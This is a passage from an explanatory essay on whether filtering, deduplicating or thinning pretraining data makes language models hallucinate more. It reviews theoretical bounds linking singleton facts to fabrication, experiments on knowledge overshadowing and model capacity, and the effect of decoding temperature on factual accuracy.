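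Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar result for a habit closer to a factual belief. A Gemini model fine-tuned on answers from a stronger Gemini model tended to doubt that the year was 2026. Deleting the 734 of the 10,000 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing the answers with ones from other companies' models removed the habit.

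If pretraining works in the same way, both sides of the dispute over filtering have a weaker case. Deleting false pages may leave a misconception in place when other text implies it, and adding true pages might do more good. Deleting true pages may also leave intact an association that the rest of the corpus supports. But the analogy does not extend to isolated facts, because a model cannot learn a minor chess player's date of birth from coding problems, though it can pick up a polite manner from them.

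## Do models invent more when facts are repeated less?

The argument's second premise is that a model trained without the deleted text gives correct continuations a lower probability. This is most plausible for isolated facts, such as a minor chess player's date of birth. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a similar result for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They showed that the larger the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, the more false statements a well-fitted model must generate. Filters change how often facts appear, so they can raise or lower this minimum number of false statements.

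### The lower bound

The share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once is the singleton rate. (Kalai and Vempala call such facts monofacts.) Leaving out two small terms, the theorem is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration

The hallucination rate here is the share of false statements among those the model generates when it writes freely, with no question to answer.

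Kalai and Vempala illustrate the idea with posts about lunch, such as one reporting that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. We can estimate the share of future posts that will report a lunch missing from the corpus by taking each post in the corpus and looking for the same lunch in the other posts. The search fails exactly when the lunch appears only once, so the share of failed searches is the singleton rate. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and for a large sample it comes very close to the true share of unseen facts.

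If the singleton rate is 20%, about a fifth of future posts will report lunches that do not appear in the training text. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often statements occur, so it must assign about a fifth of its probability to statements absent from that text. The training text gives no way to tell which of these lunches took place, and for each real one there are a vast number of equally plausible ones that never happened. Almost all of that fifth therefore goes to false statements, and about one in five posts the model generates is fabricated.

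This version of calibration is a weak requirement. A model is calibrated if, when all possible statements are grouped by the probability it gives them, each group's total probability matches the group's share of natural text. Individual statements need not match, so a model can spread a fifth of its probability evenly over millions of unseen lunches and still be calibrated. Miscalibration is the total mismatch across the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

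A model can avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. For example, a model that only repeats its training posts never generates a false one. It gives no probability to unseen posts, which make up a fifth of future posts, so its miscalibration is at least 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. The minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models could not be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated but useless model whose hallucination rate does not exceed the singleton rate.

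The central assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that knowing some of them, such as some people's birthdays, gives no hint about the others. This excludes facts that follow a pattern a model can learn, such as the inequality 572 < 120,523 or the meals of someone who eats the same lunch every day. The proof also assumes that each document states at most one fact, that every training statement is true, and that the documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes. Real corpora don't fit any of these assumptions exactly. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some departures, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum.

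The theorem also doesn't explain why models became notorious for inventing references, which shows that repetition in the corpus doesn't always prevent fabrication. Authors publicise their work, so the title of a book or article usually appears many times, and the theorem's minimum fabrication rate for titles should be near zero. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the cause is limited capacity, because a model has to fit titles into its parameters alongside everything else it learns.

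### Error-free text still leads to errors

OpenAI released an extension of the theorem in 2025, and Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in 2026. The extension covers questions and abstentions as well as free writing. It starts from the idea that generating only valid statements is harder than recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text and half are random plausible errors. The language model serves as the judge. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Again leaving out a small term, Kalai and colleagues prove that:

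error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test that the judge gets wrong) − miscalibration

Suppose a fifth of true statements fall below the threshold because the model had no way to learn them. True statements make up half the test, so these are a tenth of it, and doubling that gives a fifth. A calibrated model assigns about a fifth of its probability to all the statements below the threshold combined. Nearly all of those statements are errors, so the model generates errors about a fifth of the time.

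Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that the mismatch at the threshold equals the slope of the training penalty when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If the slope is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the penalty, so a well-trained model should end up with little mismatch. Later training stages have other goals. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A system that answers from a fixed database, and otherwise says it does not know, would never hallucinate.

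For questions about arbitrary facts, the extension again gives a minimum error rate equal to the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some small terms. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, the small terms total about one percentage point. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time, even if the training examples include many abstentions.

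Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. The theorem therefore does not support the second premise for common associations like these. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

All the training statements in these proofs are true, so the errors are fabrications rather than learned falsehoods, and a filter that removed every false statement would not prevent them. Kalai and colleagues reject the natural conjecture that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions would cure most hallucinations. But they expect false training text to raise the error rate further, so their result is not a reason to keep false text.

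### How filtering changes the singleton rate

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements. A hundred facts appear once each, and 150 facts appear six times each, which accounts for the other 900 statements. The singleton rate is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. (For so small a corpus the theorem's small terms would swamp this figure, so read every count as millions.)

If a filter keeps each statement with probability one sixth, regardless of its content, about 167 statements remain. Of the 100 facts that appeared once, about 17 remain. A fact that appeared six times now appears exactly once with probability 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or 0.40, which adds about 60 more facts that appear once. In total, about 77 of the 167 remaining statements, or 46%, are facts that appear only once.

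Two other ways of cutting the same corpus give very different results:

| Corpus | Statements | Singleton rate | Facts lost, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Each statement kept with probability 1/6 | 167 | 46% | 134 |
| Only the singletons deleted | 900 | 0% | 100 |
| Each fact cut to a single statement | 250 | 100% | 0 |

Deleting only the singletons brings the rate to zero, so the theorem no longer implies that the model must generate false statements. The model can write about the 150 remaining facts and always be right. But users don't know what the developers deleted. If they ask about all 250 facts equally often, 40% of their questions will concern facts the model has never seen, on which it must abstain or guess.

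The bound does not cover this harm because it concerns what a model generates from the filtered distribution, which no longer includes the deleted facts. The version with questions does not cover it either, because it assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

In the last row of the table, every fact survives, yet the singleton rate is 100%. Deduplication has roughly this effect if the six statements of each fact are copies. The theorem doesn't imply that a model trained on this corpus must get everything wrong, because it requires independent draws, and independent draws from 250 facts would almost never produce each fact exactly once. The singleton rate predicts fabrication when the corpus is a random sample of what people write, but after deliberate cuts,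 a corpus that has lost fewer facts can have a higher singleton rate.

Random thinning best supports the second premise, because a random part of a random sample is still a random sample, so the theorem still applies. A quality filter has a similar effect if a fact appears on pages written in different styles. But if the pages share a style that the filter scores badly, the filter removes them together, and the effect is closer to deleting the singletons.

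Much of the rise from 10% to 46% also comes from the example's made-up numbers, in which no fact appears hundreds of times. Badhe and colleagues describe web corpora as following steep power laws, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. In some such distributions, the number of singletons grows with the square root of the corpus size. Cutting the corpus to a sixth would then multiply the singleton rate by √6, or about 2.4, rather than the example's 4.6.

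### Tests with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to train in the thousands. (The figures here come from the February 2026 version.) Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To vary the singleton rate, they repeated each fact a random number of times and then drew 10,000 statements from the resulting collection.

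They trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before. These models can easily combine parts of true rows into a false one. After a director's name, a model may add the genre of one of his other films, and after "Drama" the year of any drama. Each model generated 10,000 new rows. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false rows rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose as well, which is why the bound allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate.

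This confirms the direction of the effect, but the experiment does not simulate filtering. The number of training statements stayed fixed, so a corpus with few singletons also contained fewer different facts. With no singletons, 10,000 statements can cover at most 5,000 facts. The models with the lowest hallucination rates therefore had fewer facts to learn. The experiment also measured hallucination in statements the models generated freely, not in answers to questions about facts missing from their training data.

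In a second test, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate fixed and made the model favour 312 of its 5,000 training statements by counting each of them one extra time. In some cases this halved the share of false statements the model produced, and the effect was strongest when the singleton rate was high. The effect vanished when they repeated all 5,000 statements, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged. Repetition therefore helped these models by concentrating probability on a few statements rather than by giving each fact a second mention.

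Miao and Kearns then moved to neural networks, fine-tuning four small models on synthetic biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, home town, college and job. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster. For the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%.

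The repetition made free writing more reliable but held back further gains in recall. The researchers tested recall by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", and checking its most likely completion. Errors on this test levelled off after they introduced the repetition, but continued to fall slowly without it.

The result also depended on the kind of model. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination. Early repetition reduced it, but only by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little or no difference in any of the four models. The 40% figure is therefore weak support for adding repetition to a chatbot's training.

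Miao and Kearns conclude that their results challenge the assumption that deduplication always helps. But they did not compare a deduplicated web corpus with an untouched one, and they deliberately chose a few examples to repeat, whereas copying on the web is accidental. They suspect that repeating singletons would work better than repeating random examples, but they did not test this. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could make it worse at learning general rules, such as those of arithmetic.

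### The case for deduplication

Most of what people copy on the web is not worth learning. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used corpus of filtered web pages. A model loses no facts when the copies are deleted, and it is more likely to recite the sentence if they are left in.

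Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after deduplication. When the model trained on the original corpus wrote freely, over 1% of its output consisted of passages copied word for word from the training text. Deduplication cut this share about tenfold. Models trained on the deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well, and in some cases their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 10% lower. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models from this experiment memorised less after deduplication.

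Reducing copying is valuable because memorised passages can include phone numbers and other private details. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an early open model, argues that developers should deduplicate for this reason even if it does not improve the model's scores. But models also have to memorise facts such as dates of birth, so a method that makes them retain less of their training text could also make them retain fewer facts. Measurements of copying and perplexity do not show whether it does.

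*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports the one contrary result on prediction. The researchers trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens of C4, either as it stood or after further deduplication. The models trained on the deduplicated version had a higher loss on the test text, meaning they predicted it less well. But the test text came from ordinary C4, duplicates included, and Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of the pages in C4's validation set had a near copy in its training set. Training on those copies makes the matching test pages easier to predict, so the higher loss may reflect a biased test rather than lost knowledge.

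How removing near copies affects facts depends on what the copies contain. Lee and colleagues observed that many near copies in a corpus of news articles were the same article on several sites. Removing these keeps the facts but can turn them into singletons. In C4, many near copies were computer-generated pages that share a template, like the tax pages mentioned earlier. Advertisements for flights on different routes are one example. Deleting one of these pages can remove a singleton, so the singleton rate can fall even though a fact has been lost.

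Lee and colleagues classed only 3% of the pages in C4 and 14% of those in the news corpus as near copies. But C4's developers had already removed some duplicates, so deduplicating a raw crawl will take out far more.

### Rare names and deleted documents

Evidence from released models loosely fits the theory. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured familiarity by how often a name appears in Wikipedia. They took the 5,000 most frequent names among its article titles and sorted them into ten groups by frequency. They then asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model, to introduce about 100 names from each group. GPT-4 split each reply into factual statements and judged them.

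Both models hallucinated least about the most-mentioned tenth of the names, which accounted for over 85% of all mentions. As mentions fell across the ten groups, the hallucination rate rose in three steps rather than steadily. This is only a correlation, and the mentions were counted in Wikipedia as a stand-in for the models' own training data. All 5,000 names were fairly common, and the models might hallucinate even more about obscure people. The method could hide this, because Li, Chen and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination only if GPT-4 judged it false, not if GPT-4 answered "unknown".

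Li, Chen and colleagues also tested 11 snapshots of one model, Baichuan 2 7B, taken as its training grew from 0.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens. Its scores on general benchmarks improved, but its hallucination rate fluctuated. The rate fell overall in biomedicine, science and open-domain questions, but results were worse in finance and education. The total amount of training text is therefore a poor guide to hallucination, which suggests that deleting much of it would not necessarily make a model hallucinate more.

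In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues came closer to testing the premise directly. They counted a document as relevant to a trivia question if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, the largest BLOOM model, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

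To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They grouped questions by number of relevant documents, sampled 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions (about 30% of C4) and trained a second model from scratch. The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but accuracy barely changed on those with few, because the first model had also got most of those wrong.

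Part of the drop could be due to the smaller corpus, since the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. But the drop was concentrated in questions with many deleted documents, which supports the researchers' view that the deletions caused it. In a manual check of 300 relevant documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. The experiment therefore removed many documents that only mentioned two names together, as well as those that stated the fact, and it cannot separate the effects of removing each kind.

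Kandpal and colleagues measured accuracy rather than hallucination, and did not report abstentions separately. But each prompt began with four questions and their answers, so most failures were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions. The model always output its most likely next token, so any fabrications did not come from random sampling.

The experiment supports the second premise for a filter that deletes every relevant document, but ordinary filters rarely do that to a common fact. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, including C4, Wikipedia and the Pile. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. So corpora collected and filtered in different ways covered much the same facts well. The rankings don't show how many documents each fact lost, but the BLOOM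 results suggest that a moderate loss matters little. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If the same relationship held when documents were removed at random, keeping only a sixth of each fact's documents would lower accuracy by about eight points.

Deleting documents about a rare fact does damage only if the model would have learned the fact from them. The 4.8-billion-parameter model had learned few rare facts, so it could lose little. But in the BLOOM family, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with model size. Large models can learn facts from a few pages that small models miss, so deleting those pages harms large models more.

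## Common associations as a cause of wrong answers

A model can get a rare fact wrong even if the page that states it stays in the corpus, because text about a more common fact makes a different answer more likely. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Rome, instead of Florence, as the capital of Arno, a department of Napoleon's empire. Rome is a far more common answer to questions about capitals. In such cases, deleting some of the text about the more common fact could raise the probability of the right answer, contrary to the second premise.

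### How a common fact displaces a rare one

Liu, Lv and colleagues explain the error with an invented corpus that contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". They split each fact into a subject s (the brand), a relation p (the colour of its shoes) and an object o (red or blue). Training then pushes up a weighted sum:

ξ₁ × P(o₁ | s₁, p) + ξ₂ × P(o₂ | s₂, p)

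Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are how many times the common and the rare fact appear. (The actual training penalty uses the logarithms of these probabilities.) Nearly all the weight is on Brand A, and a model can make that term large by writing "red" after "shoes are", whatever the brand. It then learns P(o | p), the usual answer for the relation, instead of P(o | s, p), the answer for this subject, so it answers "red" when a user asks about Brand B.

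The penalty for this shortcut is very small. A model that ignores the brand and gives red a probability of 1,000/1,001 has an average penalty of about 0.008 per sentence for the colour. If the two brands were equally common, the penalty for ignoring the brand would be 0.69. But the formula doesn't imply that a model must take the shortcut. The two terms have different subjects, so a model with enough capacity and training can bring both probabilities close to 1.

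Models make this kind of error in experiments. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named it knowledge overshadowing and found that it occurs even when every training statement is true, so removing false statements from the training data would not prevent it.

For a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the same team trained models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their tokens and differed in a short stretch that determined the ending, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". The popular kind outnumbered the rare kind by between 2 and 100 to one. The researchers measured how often a model gave the popular ending to the rare prompt, and divided this by how often it completed the popular prompt correctly. The result,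 R, rose with the logarithm of the ratio P between popular and rare statements:

R = α × log(P / P꜀)

The constants α and P꜀ come from fitting the results. Under this law, halving the popular text lowers R by the same amount whether the ratio falls from 100 to 50 or from 4 to 2.

R also rose with model size, which is surprising because larger models usually recall more facts, as *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports. Liu, Lv and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on questions mostly about little-known subjects, and the models' accuracy was 13%, 16% and 19%, respectively. A larger model may confuse more of the artificial pairs and still get more rare facts right overall.

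The most direct evidence from released models comes from multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that accuracy changed greatly when the questions stayed the same and only the fame of the wrong options varied. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, Marie de' Medici, who gets far fewer page views on Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues define such shortcuts as cases where the training text pairs the topic with the wrong answer more often than with the answer the question supports.

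Filters could influence these preferences. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the open OLMo models' judgments of who is more popular with how often each name appears in their 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. The judgments matched those counts better than they matched popularity on Wikipedia. If a filter removed many mentions of one name and few of another, the model would probably favour the first name less.

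Xiao Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact itself. This is enough to answer simple questions but transfers poorly to reasoning. Training on text that implied a fact without stating it worked better. Removing a web page related to a fact may therefore do little harm if the page only puts two names near each other, but a page from which a reader could infer the fact may be more useful than one that states it.

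### Suppressing the popular answer

Liu, Lv and colleagues looked for a remedy that doesn't change the corpus. They call changing the corpus's distribution "ill-advised" because it can introduce new biases, but they didn't test this by comparing corpora. The warning applies to adding copies of rare facts as much as to deleting common text.

Their method, PretrainRL, trains a base model further. They first find wrong answers to which the model gives high probability, using beam search, a form of decoding that follows many likely answers at once. For each type of question, they collect the 20 wrong answers that come up most often. They then train the model on pairs of a right answer and one of these wrong ones. They use direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, to raise the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, while continuing ordinary next-token training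 on the right answer.

They compared this with ordinary continued training on PopQA, a set of questions generated from the database Wikidata:

| Model | Measure | Before | Continued training | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | accuracy | 13.05% | 29.97% | 37.69% |
| Qwen3-4B | hit ratio | 31.60% | 60.36% | 66.39% |
| Qwen3-8B | accuracy | 16.32% | 38.53% | 48.61% |
| Qwen3-8B | hit ratio | 37.06% | 69.17% | 74.92% |
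| Llama3-8B | accuracy | 23.66% | 13.40% | 50.16% |
| Llama3-8B | hit ratio | 48.69% | 33.18% | 51.38% |

The hit ratio is the share of questions for which at least one of 50 answers from beam search is right, so higher is better. Liu, Lv and colleagues abbreviate it to HR, the same abbreviation Zhang and colleagues use for hallucination rate.

The models were tested on the same questions they were trained on. The training set was the 13,000 PopQA questions repeated three times, and the paper describes no held-out set. The accuracy figures therefore show how well each model learned those answers, not whether it would invent fewer answers to other questions.

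The methods can still be compared, since all of them used the same questions. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary training on the right answers produced 17 of the 25 percentage points gained. Preference training alone lowered accuracy to 9.67%, although it raised accuracy from 20.65% to 33.84% on a second set of questions from Wikidata. So on PopQA, Qwen3-4B mainly needed to see the rare facts more often, and suppressing popular answers helped only when added to ordinary training. Llama3-8B was an exception, because ordinary training made it less accurate and combining the two methods more than doubled its accuracy.

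Liu, Lv and colleagues also take the original hit ratios as a sign that the models already contained many of the right answers but ranked popular ones above them. Before training, Qwen3-4B had the right answer among its 50 attempts for 32% of questions but gave it first for only 13%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 50 attempts will often include the right country or occupation by luck, and a hit can have a negligible probability. When they asked what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, came 29th with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. Removing some of the text about more famous capitals would be unlikely to move such an improbable answer to first place.

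Ordinary training on rare facts effectively changes the corpus, and Liu, Lv and colleagues report a side effect that fits their warning. On the Wikidata questions, this training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy, but the average probability of the right answer fell from 4.44% to 2.57%. However, this average includes only questions with a hit. Training increased the number of hits, and if the new ones had low probabilities, they could have lowered the average without the model forgetting anything.

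### Facts competing for storage

A model may also lose facts because it has no room for them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much small models could store from invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives a similar maximum of about 2.2 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

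They then mixed the useful biographies with junk. Only an eighth of the tokens came from the useful set, and the rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Longer training recovered most of the loss. After 1,000 appearances, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 appearances without junk. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, cut the twentyfold loss to twofold.

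When the other seven eighths instead described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models learned the useful facts as well as they had without any junk. So the harm came from facts that appeared too rarely for the models to learn. The junk biographies were as well written as the useful ones, and nothing in them was false. The nearest equivalent in a real corpus is text full of facts that appear only once, such as the serial numbers of random products, which Allen-Zhu and Li mention as an example of useless information. Deleting such text could help a model learn other facts.

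Repetition does harm in the shoe example but not in Allen-Zhu and Li's study, probably because they assigned the biographical details at random. When a thousand people are spread over 200 birthplaces, no city is dominant enough for the model to fall back on. In the shoe example, every extra sentence about Brand A makes "red" more dominant.

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) develop a way to choose what to delete from training data. They show that when the facts in the data contain more information than a model can store, the model remembers fewer of them than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare.

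A model without room for every fact in its training data can waste the capacity it has. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 equally common facts, each with 1,024 possible answers. Storing one fact takes 10 bits, and the model has room for 5,000 bits. It could learn 500 facts completely and answer about half of all questions correctly. Or it could store 5 bits about every fact, which narrows each question to 32 possible answers, and answer about 3% correctly. The training penalty is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the first. But if the model never abstains, the second produces almost twice as many false answers. Deleting 500 of the facts removes the problem, because the model then has room to learn the rest completely.

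Ye and colleagues select text using only training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. They aim to limit the number of facts and even out how often each appears. According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that the model cannot learn and puts more emphasis on rarer ones that it can. On partly synthetic data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. Ye and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small, which has 110 million parameters, from scratch on an annotated copy of Wikipedia. With their selection, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

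This is the best evidence that deleting true text can increase what a model knows. It is weak support for ordinary filters, which select text without information about which facts a model is failing to learn. The model was also tiny. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, it could store about 220 million bits, a capacity Wikipedia would easily exceed. A model thousands of times larger can store much more, though it also trains on far more than Wikipedia. The method also doesn't help with questions about the deleted facts.

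### When an unusual text spreads

Rare text can disturb common knowledge too. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model write 1,320 short texts, called "Outlandish". The texts range from plain facts to scrambled words, and each contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". One fanciful passage about hurricanes links joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers mixed one text at a time into a model's training and then had the model complete unrelated sentences on the same theme. After training on the hurricane passage, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

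The best predictor of this leakage was how surprising the keyword had been before training. Training also raised the keyword's probability in unrelated sentences if the model had initially given it a probability below about one in 1,000 in the text, but there was little leakage above that threshold. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and was already clear after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart.

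Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the leakage. The first was to rewrite some of the worst texts so that intermediate steps before the keyword made it less surprising. This cut the leakage by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The second was to discard the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters, which cut the leakage by 96% in PaLM 2. The model still learned the text in both cases. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. Leakage grew along with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma.

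These results are a reason to delete bizarre claims, since a few presentations of one can affect answers on other subjects. But true statements can also be surprising, depending on what else the model has been trained on. If a filter removes the pages that lead up to an unusual fact and leaves only the bare statement, the fact may affect unrelated answers more. The rewriting experiment gives some support for this, though it added explanations to a text rather than deleting related pages from a corpus. The main experiments also put the text into one of every eight training examples for 20 to 40 steps in a row, far more often than a single web page would appear in pretraining.

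### Thinning common text

Overshadowing depends on the ratio of mentions of a common fact to mentions of a rare one, but learning the rare fact also depends on how many times it appears. Suppose a corpus mentions the common fact 10,000 times and the rare one ten times. Deleting 99% of the common mentions leaves 100, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 10. By the logarithmic law, that should make the popular wrong answer much less frequent, while leaving plenty of support for the common fact. A filter that deletes 99% of all mentions, common and rare alike, also leaves about 100 of the common fact, but it has about a 90% chance of deleting all ten mentions of the rare one. If it does, the training data contains only the popular answer.

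Thinning should therefore help when it is selective and when many similar questions share one dominant wrong answer. It should help small models most, if the freed space and training time go to rarer facts that they can learn. It should hurt when the filter removes rare facts at the same rate as common ones. It can also hurt when the popular answer is right, which is why *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* warns against simply penalising popularity. Counting mentions won't be enough in every case. In tests on 24 models, *Beyond Scaling* predicted accuracy significantly better from a combination of a fact's frequency, its specificity and the model's size than from repetition.

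Kandpal and colleagues found similar frequency rankings across five corpora, which suggests that ordinary filters leave common facts common relative to rare ones. Such filtering would leave most overshadowing in place while removing pages from which a model could learn the rare facts.

Deduplication is more selective, because it removes the most from the most widely copied text. It should reduce overshadowing if the copies all give the same popular answer. But it also removes repetitions of an obscure fact that appears only in copies of one text, and repetition made some of Miao and Kearns's small models fabricate less.

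## Are fabrications low-probability continuations?

After the blunt filter in the Ruritania example, the right capital, Strelsau, has a probability of 18%, and 49 wrong cities share the other 82%, at about 1.7% each. Plain sampling therefore usually produces a wrong city, while greedy decoding produces Strelsau. The argument's third premise is that fabrications arise as draws from many unlikely continuations like these. The fourth is that they reach the user as confident statements rather than abstentions.

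### How much the decoder matters

Strelsau is 11 times as likely as any one of its 49 equal rivals, so at temperature T the chance of a right answer is:

P(Strelsau) = 11^(1/T) / (11^(1/T) + 49)

| Decoder setting | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 98% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 71% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 39% |
| Temperature 1 | 18% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.9 | 20% |
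| Temperature 2 | 6% |

Top-p sampling hardly helps here, because the wrong cities are equally likely and 43 of the 49 can still be sampled. It works better when a few good options are much more likely than the bad ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives a toy example in which a Chinese word has a more than 16% chance of appearing among English ones. Lowering p to 0.7 removes it. In the Ruritania example, the same setting would raise the probability of Strelsau only to 26%.

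Experiments confirm that random sampling lowers accuracy. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested five models on three sets of questions. For each model and set, they picked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, then asked each one ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell steadily in all five models. The smaller Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lost less. The design somewhat overstates the harm because it leaves out questions the model got wrong at temperature zero, some of which it might have answered correctly with random sampling.

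Fastowski and colleagues also measured how spread out each model's probabilities were at temperature zero, and the temperature at which the model first answered a question correctly less than half the time. If the third premise is right, answers with more spread-out probabilities should fail at lower temperatures. They did, but the correlation averaged only −0.48 for most models and was −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

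Other tests found much the same effect of temperature. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) sampled five answers per prompt from Pythia-12B, an open base model. At higher temperatures, the model repeated itself less but hallucinated more and produced fewer correct facts, and top-p sampling showed the same trend. In *HalluDial*'s (2024) conversations, the hallucination rate stayed low and fairly stable at low temperatures and then rose suddenly, much as the errors do in the Ruritania table. The exception is *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), which found no significant effect. That may be because a problem gives the model information to work from, while the model has to recall an isolated fact from memory.

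Randomness also causes more errors at some points in a text than at others. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) hypothesizes that it harms factual accuracy most late in a sentence, when fewer words would keep the sentence true, so its decoder lowers p as the sentence goes on. In mathematics, *Control the Temperature* (2025) traces errors to particular numbers in a solution, where the model's probabilities were spread out and a random pick tended to make the result wrong.

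Yet removing the randomness leaves most errors in place. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a small model that answers questions about images hallucinated 34% of the time under greedy decoding, compared with 35% and 38% under two sampling methods. Both methods discard very unlikely tokens, so plain sampling might have done worse. These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that the kind of error, if any, usually stayed the same when they changed the decoder.

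The Ruritania example makes greedy decoding look better than it is, because the most likely city happens to be the right one. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's most likely answer is right. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, used a language model to group answers with the same meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the 50 with how often it was right. On trivia and other factual questions, the two figures matched closely for nearly all base models that answered directly.

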